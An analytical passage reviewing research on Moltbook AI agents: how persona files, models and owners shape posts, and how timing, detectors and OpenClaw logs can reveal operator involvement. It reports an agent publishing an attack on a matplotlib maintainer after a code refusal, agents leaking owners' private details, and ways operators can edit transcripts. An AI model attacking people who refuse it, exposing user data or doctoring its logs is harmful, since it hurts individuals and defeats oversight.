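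All thirteen agents had the same HEARTBEAT.md, which listed seven steps for every session. Each agent had to check its notifications, read the newest posts, comment on ones that interested it, upvote, follow other agents, write a post of its own "if inspired", and save a note. The researchers had therefore largely determined that the agents would post or comment, whatever their persona or model.

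The four persona files described very different characters. Oracle speaks rarely and briefly, Explainer unpacks every idea, Contrarian challenges any consensus, and Mirror adopts the tone of whoever it is talking to. For each agent, Wilson and colleagues calculated the average number of words per post or comment, question marks per sentence, phrases of disagreement per sentence (such as "I disagree", "However" and "But"), and hedges per word (such as "maybe"). They also counted the communities in which each agent posted or commented.

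| Agent | Difference from the control | Words | Questions | Disagreement | Hedges | Communities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | None | 92 | 7.8% | 10.8% | 0.26% | 8 |
| Oracle | Persona file | 9 | 0% | 3.2% | 0% | 5 |
| Explainer | Persona file | 261 | 6.2% | 10.6% | 0.33% | 9 |
| Contrarian | Persona file | 122 | 23.4% | 32.7% | 0.92% | 7 |
| Mirror | Persona file | 84 | 4.8% | 7.7% | 0.09% | 4 |
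| Claude Opus 4.7 | Model | 216 | 2.1% | 16.3% | 0.26% | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Model | 191 | 1.6% | 20.2% | 0.48% | 1 |
| GPT 5.4 | Model | 96 | 0% | 15.4% | 0.34% | 1 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Model | 144 | 2.6% | 13.6% | 0.22% | 6 |
| Maverick | Rules: free to act, with memory | 89 | 18.6% | 6.3% | 0.26% | 8 |
| Drifter | Rules: free to act, no memory | 66 | 5.1% | 5.8% | 0.19% | 5 |
| Sentinel | Rules: cautious, with memory | 85 | 5.0% | 4.8% | 0.21% | 4 |
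| Ghost | Rules: cautious, no memory | 93 | 5.3% | 7.0% | 0.21% | 11 |

The paper's abstract calls the persona file "the dominant behavioral lever", mainly because average length ranged from 9 to 261 words across persona files. Both extremes come from files that call for short or long answers. Oracle's includes "One precise sentence beats a paragraph", and Explainer's calls for complete answers and a structure for long ones. Without those two, the averages ranged from 84 to 122 words across persona files and from 92 to 216 across the five models. Similarly, Contrarian's file calls for disagreement and produced by far the highest rate of it, but the other persona files differed less than the models did. In this experiment, a persona file clearly outweighed the choice of model when it directly addressed the measured behaviour. Later in the paper, Wilson and colleagues conclude that no single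 layer dominates everywhere.

Neither Oracle nor GPT 5.4 asked any questions. Oracle's persona file forbids them, but GPT 5.4 had the default file, which doesn't. Someone who read only their comments couldn't tell that just one of them had a written rule against questions.

The results have several weaknesses as evidence about causes. Each condition had only one agent, and Wilson and colleagues report no significance tests. The 400 sessions don't make up for this, because an agent carries its history from one session to the next, so an early accident can become a habit, as it did for the island agent that kept drawing. The agents could also influence one another, and the Sonnet and GPT agents replied to each other in at least one thread. Some sessions produced nothing visible because of Moltbook's posting limits, and the software sometimes compressed an agent's older history into a summary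 partway through the week.

The message that woke the agents also differed between groups. The control and the four persona agents were told to engage "per your SOUL.md personality", the rules group to follow its operational rules, and the model group simply to engage with the platform, so only the persona comparison changed one thing at a time. The other four models all disagreed more often than Gemini, but part of that difference could come from the message. The wording may also explain why Maverick and Drifter, in the rules group, disagreed only about half as often as the control despite an explicit instruction to express opinions and take positions.

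Wilson and colleagues suggest that Ghost visited eleven communities because an agent without memory doesn't form attachments. But Drifter had no memory either and visited five. With one agent of each kind, chance is at least as good an explanation.

The measures are the main limitation for advocacy. "But" counts as disagreement whichever side the agent is on, so a post in favour of accepting agents' code and a post against it could get identical scores. The experiment also can't show whether Contrarian's file would make Opus more or less combative than Gemini, because every persona agent ran on Gemini and every agent in the model group had the default persona file.

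### Model and persona in one text

To see how personas and models combine, a researcher has to run the same personas on several models. Roytburg and Ippolito (2026) did this on a simulated social network in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*. They based each persona on a real Moltbook agent and put its name, biography and up to five of its earlier posts into the system prompt. Across 214 simulations, they rotated the personas among five open models from different companies, which wrote 145,090 posts and comments.

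They then trained a simple program to identify which model had written a text. It turned each text into a list of numbers, v, with one entry for each word, two-word phrase or short run of letters. An entry is high if the item is common in that text but rare in others. For each model m, the program learned a list of weights uₘ and a constant bₘ, and it calculated:

p(model m | text) = exp(bₘ + uₘ · v) / Σⱼ exp(bⱼ + uⱼ · v)

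The program gives a model a higher probability when a text contains a phrase which that model uses much more than the others. On texts outside its training data, it identified the right model 92% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing among five. Accuracy was still 90% when the texts came from personas that were not in its training data. A second program of the same kind identified the right persona out of 43 for 32.6% of texts, compared with 2.3% for random guessing.

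Both programs can succeed on the same text because they rely on different features of it. GLM-4 often wrote "beautifully captures" and "resonates deeply", while Gemma tended to write "stop trying" and "just fancy". Words such as "roblox" and "ferrari" tended to depend on the persona. A comment that a post "beautifully captures" the appeal of vintage Ferraris would therefore contain evidence of both the model and the persona. Roytburg and Ippolito also identified the model behind 76% of agents, but the persona behind only 22%, using a representation that mostly captures style. This suggests that the model is easiest to recognise from the style and the persona from the subject.

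Picking one of 43 personas is harder than picking one of five models, and the two accuracies aren't shares of a total, so 92% and 32.6% don't mean that the model had about three times the influence of the persona. Accuracy also depends heavily on the amount of text. When Roytburg and Ippolito pooled all of an agent's posts, a method based on words identified the model for 80% of agents and the persona for 73%. A method based on meaning identified the persona slightly more often than the model, at 83% to 79%.

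Models also differed in how clearly they expressed a persona. Using only one model's texts at a time, the program identified the persona in 50.8% of Gemma's texts but only 22.3% of Qwen's. The persona prompts came from the same pool, so this difference supports the argument that a persona file's effect depends partly on the model's weights.

Someone could try this method on the matplotlib post, but the program can only choose among models it was trained on, so it would give a wrong answer if the real author weren't one of them. Even a correct answer would identify only which model wrote the words. The persona signal also isn't purely human, because each prompt included earlier posts that an unidentified model had written on Moltbook.

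### Two studies that seem to conflict

Two other studies measured the persona's influence as a share of variance and got very different results.

In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) found that the persona affected models' answers far more than the choice of model did. They told seven models to be a person with low, moderate or high levels of ADHD symptoms, or gave them no persona. Each model described a typical workday and filled in a questionnaire about its symptoms, scored from 0 to 36. Across 3,473 conversations, the persona explained 92.3% of the variance in these self-reports and the choice of model explained 0.3%. Three language models that hadn't seen the personas also rated the workday descriptions. The persona explained 89.5% of the variance in those ratings and the choice of model explained 2.6%.

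The self-report figure is less impressive than it looks, because a model that fills in a questionnaire about its attention span with that attention span described in its prompt is nearly copying. In a second experiment with longer conversations, self-reports under the high-symptom persona hardly changed between the 6th and 18th turns (28.2 to 28.4), but the raters' scores fell from 17.5 to 14.0. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues point out that the conversation may have moved to subjects where symptoms don't show. Even so, an agent could keep describing itself as combative after its posts have become mild.

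Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026), in *The Story Shapes the Agent*, found that the story around a task affected the agent's behavior much more than the persona did. They built three text games with the same stages and the same four kinds of action: reading documents, talking to characters, running tests and moving between places. The agent investigates a disease in one game, repairs a computer system in another and solves a theft in a mansion in the third. Three models played each game with ten personas, for 1,890 sessions in total. The personas described ways of learning, such as skimming for patterns or preferring conversation.

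GPT-4o spent 58% of its actions on reading and 6% on talking in the computer game, compared with 24% and 29% in the disease game. The other two models showed the same pattern. For reading, talking and testing, the story explained between 5 and 31 times as much variance as the persona. The exception was Llama-3.1-70B's movement, where the persona explained slightly more variance (25%) than the story (21%).

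These results are compatible because the two experiments varied different things. In *Stable Personas*, every model had the same task of describing a workday, so the task couldn't account for any of the variance. The personas ranged from almost no symptoms to severe ones, and the questionnaire measured those same symptoms. Wang and colleagues deliberately used milder personas, half of which didn't clearly favour any one action, and they measured what the agents did rather than how they described themselves. Within a single game, their personas also had large effects, explaining up to 64% of the variance on average and moving success rates from 0% to 100%.

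The three games weren't perfectly matched. The agent was a student in one, a support engineer in another and a detective in the third, and each of these roles is itself a small persona. The computer game also had five characters to talk to, while the others had seven. But these differences are too small to explain most of the drop from 29% to 6%.

The story matters for advocacy because a refusal can suggest one too. With the same model and the same SOUL.md, an agent could respond very differently to a refusal over a failed test, which suggests a story about debugging, than to a refusal because it isn't human, which suggests one about exclusion.

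Wang and colleagues also investigated why some personas had similar effects in every game. One of the most consistent was described as learning through "conversation and discussion". When they rewrote that description in abstract terms, such as "collaborative epistemic exchange", its average correlation across games dropped from 0.22 to 0.01. They conclude that a persona carries over better when its words match actions the agent can take. The rewritten version is also much harder to understand, which may account for some of the drop. If they are right, though, an instruction like "blog frequently", which MJ Rathbun's operator gave, should have a more consistent effect across situations than "Have strong opinions".

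### Working out a variance share by hand

The percentages in these studies are the same kind of measure as those in the political sycophancy study by Fu and colleagues. They depend on what the researcher chose to compare, as a small example shows. Suppose we run two models with two persona files each and count how many runs out of 100 end in a post advocating for AI contributors. The table shows three such experiments, with invented numbers.

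| Second persona file and second model | Model A, plain file | Model A, second file | Second model, plain file | Second model, second file | Persona's share | Model's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combative file, model B | 10 | 50 | 20 | 60 | 94% | 6% |
| Opinionated file, model B | 10 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 50% | 50% |
| Opinionated file, model C | 10 | 20 | 50 | 60 | 6% | 94% |

In the first row, the four results average 35. They differ from that average by −25, 15, −15 and 25, and the squares of these differences add up to 1,700. To get the persona's part, we replace each result with the average for its file, which is 15 for the plain file and 55 for the combative one. Both are 20 away from 35, so the persona's part is 4 × 20² = 1,600, or 94% of the total. The averages for the two models are 30 and 40, each 5 away from 35, so the model's part is 4 × 5² = 100, or 6%.

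The second row replaces the combative file with a milder one, and the persona file's share of the variance drops to 50%. The third row keeps the same files but replaces model B with model C, and the share drops to 6%. Model A with the opinionated file is unchanged between these rows, writing the post in 20 runs out of 100 in both. The share fell because we compared that agent with a different model.

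These examples also leave out effects that appear only when a particular model is paired with a particular persona file. If one model writes 40 posts with one file, and the other three pairings produce none, then the file, the model and their combination each account for a third of the variance. *Stable Personas* had no separate term for combinations, so any such effects are included in its unexplained variance.

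In *Stable Personas*, the persona's share of the variance depends on which personas are compared and which measure is used. We can estimate that share from the paper's published averages and standard deviations. With all four conditions, the persona accounts for about 93% of the variance in self-reports, close to the reported figure. With only the moderate persona and the no-persona condition, where self-reports averaged 18.5 and 14.7, it accounts for about 14%. For the raters' scores, the same two conditions still give about 74%, because models without a persona showed few symptoms in their workday descriptions.

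The range of models matters just as much. Roytburg and Ippolito calculated how much of the variation in comments per post depended on the model that wrote the posts and how much on the persona. In networks with two models, the model explained 10.2% and the persona 8.6%. In networks with four, the model explained 31.7% and the persona 5.6%. Leaving out a single model could reverse the order in the two-model networks. Without the runs that included GLM-4, the persona explained 13.3% and the model only 2.3%. Without the runs that included Magistral, the model stayed ahead, explaining 25.2% to the persona's 9.2%.

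The models can differ substantially even when the model accounts for a small share of the variance. In *Stable Personas*, the raters gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an average of 10.0 under the moderate persona and GPT 5.1 an average of 18.6, a large gap on a 36-point scale. This gap contributes little to the total variance only because the gap between the low and high personas is so much larger. The model's share also leaves out anything that all the models have in common. If training made every model favor AI contributors to the same degree, the model's share would be zero.

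A variance share describes how the results in a set differ from one another, so none of these percentages applies to a single post. It would make no sense to say that MJ Rathbun's attack was 92% persona file, or that the situation mattered 31 times as much.

### Do agents resemble their owners?

An operator can also influence an agent just by using it, without editing any file. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, looked for signs of this on Moltbook, which publicly links agents to their owners' Twitter accounts. For 10,659 pairs of agents and owners, they compared the agent's posts from the site's first week with up to ten of the owner's recent tweets, using 43 features covering topics, values, emotions and style.

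For each feature, the researchers ranked the owners and the agents and calculated how well the two rankings matched, from 0 (no relation) to 1 (identical order). On 37 of the 43 features, agents resembled their owners more than chance would explain. Randomly reassigning agents to owners removed the resemblance, so a site-wide interest in AI or cryptocurrency can't account for it.

The resemblance between owners and their agents was weak. The median correlation was about 0.07, and the highest, for the use of capital letters, was 0.17. If the relation has roughly a bell-curve form, a correlation of 0.07 means that an owner who is above the median on a feature has an agent above the median 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The true resemblance is probably stronger, because ten tweets are a poor record of a person. Luo and colleagues also cite earlier work that found correlations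 of only 0.10 to 0.15 between one person's writing styles on two platforms. Topics matched better (a median of 0.10) than values did (0.04), which matters for advocacy because an agent's choice of subject seems to follow its owner somewhat more than the agent's moral or political leanings do.

Luo and colleagues think that most of the resemblance between agents and their owners comes from ordinary use. An OpenClaw agent talks with its owner, works on the owner's files and keeps notes, so it has plenty of material about the owner before it visits Moltbook. They prefer this explanation to deliberate instruction mainly because agents without a public biography on Moltbook still resembled their owners, and because agent-owner pairs that were alike in one respect tended to be alike in others.

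Neither reason rules out instruction. The biography is a short public text on the site, whereas SOUL.md is private, so an agent with no biography can still have a long, detailed persona file. One line such as "write the way I do" could make an agent resemble its owner in topics, values and style at once, and so could a persona file that the owner wrote in their own voice.

Their findings on privacy are better evidence that an agent can post details about its owner without being told to. By their count, 34.6% of agents revealed personal information about their owners, sometimes about health or money, that wasn't in the agent's public description. Few owners would have asked for that. The details could have come from conversations, documents, or USER.md, where an owner may have written them for other purposes. A model can also adapt to a profile of its user without being asked, as Fu and colleagues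 found with political groups.

Some owners may have written the posts themselves. When Luo and colleagues removed accounts whose posting times suggested this, at least 32 of the 37 correlations remained. They are less careful in ruling out that the agents influenced their owners. They argue that the owners' tweets came before the agents, but they collected the latest tweets as of 7 February, five days after they collected the agents' posts, and didn't exclude recent ones. An owner who had spent the week tweeting about the agent's activity would resemble it for that reason alone.

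On a scale from −1 to 1, the agents' posts averaged 0.45 for sentiment and their owners' tweets averaged 0.13. The correlations also miss this difference, because the rankings can match even when every agent is more cheerful than its owner. Individual owners can't explain the difference, which probably comes from the models' training, OpenClaw's default files or the customs of the two sites.

If an owner often tweets about AI rights and their agent posts about the same subject, the match is weak evidence that the owner ordered the post, because the agent could have picked up the subject from a chat about something else. A resemblance that comes from memory should grow with use, even in agents that still have the default persona file, and shrink when the owner deletes the agent's notes and history. A resemblance that comes from the persona file should be there on the first day and survive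 the deletion. A researcher could test the memory explanation by giving copies of one default agent the everyday chat histories of different owners, with no instructions about what to post, and checking whether the copies take up different causes.

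## Can outsiders tell from the public record?

A researcher needs an agent's files to find out whether its memory shapes its posts. Most people who come across an advocacy post have only its text, account name and timestamp. Moltbook has published more than a million posts, from advocacy to cryptocurrency spam, and several groups have used them to try to distinguish agents acting on their own from agents directed by a person.

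### Who was on Moltbook

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a forum for AI agents only, with topic boards, comments and upvotes like Reddit's. Within days, people were sharing screenshots in which agents claimed to be conscious, founded a religion called Crustafarianism and declared humanity obsolete. Ning Li's *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) cites Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who traced several of the most viral screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that did not exist on the site.

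Real posts on Moltbook were not reliable evidence either. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, an exposed database let the security firm read every agent's login key and edit an existing post. 404 Media also reported that anyone could take control of any agent. A person could publish as an "agent" with an ordinary web request, because the site had no way to check whether a model was behind an account. Moltbook had secured the database by 1 February, but the consciousness claims, the religion and the anti-human manifestos had already appeared. *When Agents Talk*, a study by 10a Labs, describes a further safeguard, a puzzle that accounts must solve before posting, but notes that a person can solve it by hand or with a language model.

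The database also listed 1.5 million agents but only about 17,000 owners, an average of 88 agents each, and Wiz concluded that the site was "largely humans operating fleets of bots". But that ratio counts registrations, few of which seem to have led to any posting. Li found posts or comments from only 55,932 accounts in the first two weeks, less than 4% of the 1.5 million. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) linked agents' profiles to 106,916 accounts on X, formerly Twitter, and all but eight of those accounts had only one agent. Their conclusion that there were no bot farms goes too far, since one person can open many X accounts, and 71% of these had a default picture and no description. Still, there is little reason to assume that the agent behind any given post was one of 88 with the same owner.

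Some research does not address this problem. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes Moltbook as having "no human users in the interaction loop", but nobody can confirm this by reading the posts.

### Measuring how regularly an agent posts

Li tried to detect human involvement from timing alone. Moltbook's instructions originally had agents check the site every four hours or more, so an agent left to itself should post at fairly even intervals, whereas a person prompts an agent at odd moments. The measure is the coefficient of variation (CoV):

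CoV = (standard deviation of the gaps between posts) / (mean gap)

Suppose an agent's gaps are 4.0, 4.1, 3.9, 4.2 and 3.8 hours. The mean is 4 hours and the standard deviation is about 0.14 hours, so the CoV is about 0.04. A second agent has gaps of 0.2, 9, 1, 14 and 0.8 hours. Its mean is similar, at 5 hours, but its standard deviation is about 5.5 hours, so its CoV is about 1.11. Li classes accounts with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced, and leaves those in between undecided.

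The revised version of the paper covers fourteen days and classifies only accounts with at least five posts, which excludes 82% of accounts. Of the rest, 15.3% fell below 0.5 and 54.8% above 1.0. An account that published one manifesto and then stopped posting would not be counted in either percentage.

The first version, dated 7 February, had very different results, with 26.5% of accounts below 0.5 and 36.8% above 1.0. It covered fewer days and required only three posts per account. The lower minimum may explain part of the difference. Three posts have two gaps, a and b, and with the formula used in the examples their CoV is |a − b| / (a + b), which can't exceed 1 however erratic the posting. Accounts with few posts therefore tend to look more regular than they are, so a stricter minimum raises the human-influenced share even if nobody's behaviour changes.

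### An unattended agent can look irregular

A heartbeat wakes an agent at even intervals, but the agent decides whether to post each time. If it posts at each wake-up with probability q, regardless of what it did before, the gaps between its posts have a CoV of √(1 − q). An agent that posts at half its wake-ups scores about 0.71, and one that posts at a fifth of them scores about 0.89. An agent scores below 0.5 only if it posts at more than three quarters of its wake-ups. So an agent that runs without human intervention and posts only when it has something to share will usually fall in the undecided group.

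Moltbook also changed the schedule during the study. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared archived copies of the site's instruction files and found that the interval between wake-ups dropped from four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February. An agent that posted at every wake-up could have 12 four-hour gaps before the change and 48 half-hour gaps after it. Its mean gap would be 1.2 hours, with a standard deviation of 1.4 hours and a CoV of about 1.17. Under Li's thresholds, this agent would count as human-influenced, even though it followed the site's timetable perfectly and its operator did nothing.

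The nearest thing to an independent check also shows that irregular timing doesn't prove a person is at the keyboard. Zerhoudi and colleagues calculated the CoV for the 100 most active accounts that were still running in March, and 99 were irregular by their threshold of 0.7. But the typical gap for these accounts was under four minutes, and the busiest account performed 58,995 actions, half of them within 0.012 seconds of the one before. No person works that fast, so the irregularity came from software acting in rapid bursts and then going idle. These figures don't directly refute the 54.8%, because they include comments, whereas Li counted only posts and dropped gaps of under a second.

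### A regular agent can be following orders

Even with a perfect measure of regularity, an outsider could answer only one of the questions about a post. The table shows four imagined agents that all post in favour of AI rights.

| | The model chose the position | The operator chose the position |
|---|---|---|
| Regular posts | A timer wakes an agent that has only the default files | A timer wakes an agent whose persona file includes "Campaign for AI rights" |
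| Irregular posts | The operator types "post something" at odd moments | The operator types "post that AI agents deserve rights" at odd moments |

The timing of posts can at best show who triggered them, while a reader who asks "operator or model?" usually wants to know where the position came from. An agent may run for weeks without a human message and argue exactly what its operator wanted, or a person may prompt every post without knowing what the agent will argue.

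A person can also write ten manifestos by hand and have a script publish one every four hours, which would give the account a CoV near zero with no model involved. Ordinary scheduling software can keep up a regular rhythm with one line of configuration, although Li argues that the effort required would cancel the benefits of automation. The revised version acknowledges that operators could schedule their prompts.

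### The shutdown as a test

Li's main evidence that the CoV measures human involvement comes from the security breach. Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours and cancelled every agent's login before it restarted on 3 February. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours afterwards, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concluded that human-operated agents came back first because their operators were there to log them in again.

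The revised version keeps this conclusion but also states the opposite. In a passage about 3 to 6 February, when 47.9% of active accounts were regular, it says that heartbeat-driven agents needed no manual reconfiguration and resumed before human operators did. The two percentages can both be right because they cover different periods, but the two explanations are incompatible. If the site cancelled every login, an agent on a timer needed a person too, as the first version said. The 36.9% also seems to be left over from the first version, and the early returners stand out much less against the revised figure of 54.8%.

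A more basic problem is that the shutdown put a long gap into the records of the accounts that came back. If an agent posts exactly every four hours before and after the shutdown, and its record has ten ordinary gaps and one of 44 hours, its mean gap is 7.6 hours, its standard deviation is 11.5 hours and its CoV is 1.5. Even with about 73 ordinary gaps, the most that fit in the fourteen days, the CoV would be slightly above 1. The method section describes removing gaps of under a second but doesn't mention removing the shutdown gap. If that gap stayed in, any agent that posted at perfectly regular intervals of four hours or less, before and after the shutdown, would count as human-influenced. Many of the accounts that returned in the first six hours must have posted before the breach, so the 87.7% could come largely from the shutdown.

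The dates are doubtful as well. According to the revised version, the site went down at 17:35 on 31 January and returned at 13:25 on 3 February, nearly 68 hours later. But in Wiz's timeline, its first message to Moltbook was at 21:48 on 31 January, four hours after the supposed shutdown. A shutdown on 1 February would fit both the 44 hours and Wiz's timeline.

Li also compared timing with signs in the posts, such as promotion, wording that suggests a completed assignment, and an exaggerated AI identity. In the first version, irregular accounts scored higher on these signs, and Li took this as confirmation of the method. In the revised version, the relation is no longer statistically significant (P = 0.20, so chance alone would produce a relation at least this strong about one time in five). Li now treats timing and content as separate dimensions of human influence. They may be, but one of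 the original reasons to trust the timing measure no longer holds.

The revised version discloses that the study had no set of posts known to be prompted or unprompted. It also includes a note that the work took less than three weeks, relied heavily on AI tools and may contain errors. Nobody appears to have published a test with known cases since. The thirteen agents that Wilson and colleagues ran on a timer would be good first test cases, because a sound method shouldn't class any of them as human-influenced.

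### Where the famous themes came from

For six themes that drew public attention, Li searched for the earliest post containing certain keywords, looked up its author's timing, and compared how common the theme was before and after the shutdown.

| Theme | Timing of first author | Fall in share of posts | Verdict in the revised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human-seeded |
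| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Human-seeded |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human-seeded |
| Anti-human manifestos | Undecided (0.88) | 7.2-fold | Human-seeded |
| "My human" | Unknown | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the platform |
| Secret language | Unknown | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

None of the six came from a clearly autonomous account, but only four of the first authors could be classified, and only 15.3% of accounts counted as autonomous. If timing had nothing to do with who starts a theme, the chance of finding no autonomous account among four would be 0.847⁴, or about 51%, and the chance that at least three of the four would be above 1.0 would be about 39%. The result is what one would expect from four accounts picked at random.

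The falls after the restart are also hard to interpret. The study treats a fall of more than half as a sign that a theme depended on human effort. "My human" fell further than consciousness did, but Li attributes its fall to an interruption in the platform's suggestions. Many new accounts were joining at the time, and casual social posts declined by 60%, so a theme's share could fall even if no operator had stopped promoting it.

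Finding a theme's first appearance is useful when the theme is a specific invention. Later posts about Crustafarianism, for example, probably descend from the line "The Church of Molt is open. 63 Prophet seats remain". Li considers the line's absurd humour a mark of human writing, though models produce that kind of joke easily. But any model could raise the subject of consciousness without having read about it on Moltbook. The earliest post to match the consciousness keywords, which included "awareness" and "existence", was about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. It need not have inspired any of the 14,783 posts and comments that matched later.

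Li also reports that human influence fades within about two rounds of replies. The evidence is mainly word counts. Posts from irregular accounts averaged 119 words, direct replies 65, and replies to those 16, while threads from regular accounts shrank more slowly. But a 16-word reply can still agree with everything in the original post. A researcher would have to record which side each reply takes to see whether an operator's position persists in other agents' replies.

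### What the platform asked for

The "my human" theme is better explained than the other themes because the platform's instructions are public. Moltbook's SKILL.md suggested that agents "share something you helped your human with today", and about 17% of posts matched the theme before the shutdown. A reader who found the phrase touching or sinister may have been reacting to the site's suggested wording. The theme's decline is less clear, because Zerhoudi and colleagues found no change to the instruction files when the site restarted.

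The same file suggested that agents "start a discussion about AI/agent life". This suggestion matters more for advocacy, because an agent can go from describing its life to complaining about it without any instruction from its operator. Li found that only 1.4% of posts clearly took up the suggestion, although a search for set phrases will miss posts that used other wording. Posts matching any of the suggested topics averaged 38 upvotes, compared with 8 for the rest. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites research in which agents shifted their writing towards whatever other agents upvoted, so a suggested topic could spread through votes to agents that never acted on the suggestion directly.

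10a Labs also found that philosophical and identity-related posts attracted more engagement than technical ones. But debates about the ethics and governance of autonomous agents were much rarer than people who knew Moltbook from screenshots would have guessed. They made up 51 of the 4,943 posts that had more than 50 comments and passed the study's filters, or about 1%.

Zerhoudi and colleagues tested the site's influence by comparing agents' behaviour before and after six changes to its instructions between 31 January and about 1 March. The last change added the line "Do NOT post just because it's been a while", and daily posts fell by 48%. After a rule against promoting cryptocurrency on the main board, such posts there fell by 83%, but their share only fell from 40.5% to 35.7% because total posting also declined. Caps on what new agents could do on their first day cut their activity by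 88%, but this result is the least informative about agents because the caps apply whether or not an agent heeds them.

General advice had much less effect than steps in the checklist that agents run at each heartbeat. This fits Li's finding that few posts followed the suggested topics. But these are before-and-after comparisons with no control group, several rules sometimes changed on the same day, and the last change was followed by only four days of data. Apart from the cryptocurrency rule, none of the six changes concerned what agents should write about, so the results are evidence about whether agents decide to post, but hardly any evidence about what position they take.

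Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute to the models whatever stayed the same through all six changes, such as a flattering tone and similar self-descriptions. That doesn't follow, because operators' persona files and OpenClaw's default text were also there throughout, and either could produce the same tone.

### Writing style and AI-text detectors

An AI-text detector estimates whether a model or a person wrote a passage. GPTZero, which sells one, ran it on posts from a single crawl of the site. *We Analyzed 134 Moltbook Posts* reports that the detector classed 87.3% of posts as AI-written, 5.2% as mixed and 6.0% as human. The eight posts classed as human drew about 42% of the comments. The sample is so small that the human share could easily be anywhere from 3% to 11%, and one or two busy threads could account for most of the comments.

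A second analysis, *Humans on Moltbook* by propensitylabs, reached nearly the opposite result, judging about two thirds of the 1,000 most popular posts to be human. It combined a language model's rating of the style, weighted at 70%, with statistics such as variation in sentence length. The share of human posts may be higher among popular posts than overall, which would explain some of the disagreement. The method also counts "emotional authenticity" and uneven sentences as signs of human writing, but an operator can ask a model for both in a persona file. Neither analysis checked its results against posts of known authorship.

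propensitylabs had earlier flagged 93 of these popular posts for seeking power, a category close to advocacy for agents, and now classed 54 of them as human. If that is right, a person typed much of what readers took for a machine's ambitions. But as the analysis itself acknowledges, a person can paste in text from a model, and an owner can instruct an agent to write about power.

A detector therefore tests only the wording of a post. A reliable "human" result suggests that no agent wrote the post, but an "AI" result does not show who chose the position. A recognisable model style does not show this either.

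### Accounts that act together

Coordination can reveal more, because it is hard to explain without a common cause. Li found four accounts that wrote 131,399 comments, about 32% of those collected up to 5 February. The revised version of the paper counts 3.86 million comments over fourteen days, of which these would be about 3%. The four accounts were active almost entirely on a single day, and when two of them commented on the same post, the median gap was 12 seconds. Li infers that one person controlled all four.

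Common control is a reasonable guess, but the 12 seconds are weaker evidence for it than they seem, because two unrelated programs that watch the same list of new posts will also comment within seconds of each other. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that half of all first comments on Moltbook arrived within a minute, and that the site's busiest days for comments fell between 4 and 6 February. The four accounts' comments were also more varied than usual, which Li concedes counts against a single operator. 10a Labs found clearer cases of common control in two spam campaigns, which at their peak produced about 5,000 posts in one minute.

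Similar opinions from many accounts are not enough to show coordination. Thousands of agents running the same few models with the same default files and the same SKILL.md will often write alike, even if their owners have no contact with one another. Identical wording is much stronger evidence. One group in Li's data consists of 118 posts with the same text, "Karma for Karma - AI Agents United - No more humans". A model asked 118 times for its views would not produce the same sentence each time, so somebody probably dictated this one or put it in a script. Agents may instead have copied it from each other, since earlier work cited by Li found that about a third of Moltbook messages were duplicates of viral templates. Posting times could help distinguish these explanations. A script would tend to publish the copies in quick succession from a few accounts, whereas copying should start with one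 post and spread to agents that had a chance to read it.

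## What can logs and repeated runs establish?

The computer that ran an agent usually holds much better evidence about a post than the post itself. Its logs can show whether the operator ordered the post. Rerunning the agent from the same starting point with one input changed can show how much the persona file or the choice of model mattered. Neither method can replace the other. A log covers only one run, and a rerun can show that the agent can post without an order but not whether someone gave it one.

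### What an OpenClaw agent leaves behind

To find out what records OpenClaw keeps, Gruber and Hilgert installed it on a virtual machine, performed one action at a time, and saved a copy of the disk after each. They compared consecutive copies to see which files each action had changed. The table lists the records that matter most for tracing a post.

| Record | What it can show | How it can mislead or go missing |
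|---|---|---|
| Settings file and its backups | The default model, the available tools, and some earlier settings | A session can use a different model, and the backups are only occasional snapshots |
| Session transcripts | Messages, tool calls and their results, changes of model, and any reasoning the provider returned | Anyone with access to the disk can edit them |
| Persona file and user profile | The agent's character and what it knew about the operator | The current version may differ from the one in force at the time |
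| Memory files | What the agent noted down | The agent writes them, so they can repeat its mistakes |
| Scheduled jobs and their history | Which actions a timer started | Either the operator or the agent may have created the job |
| Runtime logs | When each run and tool call started and ended | OpenClaw deletes them once they are more than 24 hours old |

The session transcript is the most useful of these. In the matplotlib case, an investigator could have found the tool call that published the attack and read backwards to see whether the call followed a message from the operator, a scheduled job or only the maintainer's refusal.

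A log entry labeled "user" may not have come from a person. When an agent starts a second agent to help with a task, the helper's transcript shows the first agent's request as a user message. Telegram messages are easier to verify because OpenClaw stores the time and the sender's name and account number, and the operator's phone should have another copy.

The transcript may also contain more than the operator saw, because with some models OpenClaw shows the user only the final text, not the reasoning or the details of tool calls. A draft of the post in the transcript therefore doesn't prove that the operator read it before publication.

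An operator can instruct an agent without sending it a message. If the operator uses a text editor to add "Hit back at anyone who rejects your code" to SOUL.md, the transcript won't record the edit. The software puts the file into the system prompt but doesn't save the assembled prompt. It sometimes saves a list of the files it included and the number of characters it took from each, which could show that a file's length has since changed. Gruber and Hilgert found that this list doesn't reliably survive.

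Operators control their own machines, so they can also tamper with the records. Deleting a session leaves its transcript on the disk, because OpenClaw only renames the file. Removing a single entry from the transcript is more effective, but each entry includes the identifier of the one before it, so a careless edit leaves a reference to a missing entry. The runtime logs list tool calls separately, and a call that appears there but not in the transcript suggests tampering. However, OpenClaw deletes old runtime logs at startup, so an investigator who restarts it before copying the disk may destroy this evidence.

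### Who wrote a line of the persona file?

The line in MJ Rathbun's persona file that best fits the attack is "Don't stand down", and the agent's operator claimed not to know where it came from. An investigator with access to the agent's disk could probably have traced it. The first step would be to compare the file with the default SOUL.md for the installed version of OpenClaw, since any line that appears in both probably came from the software's developers.

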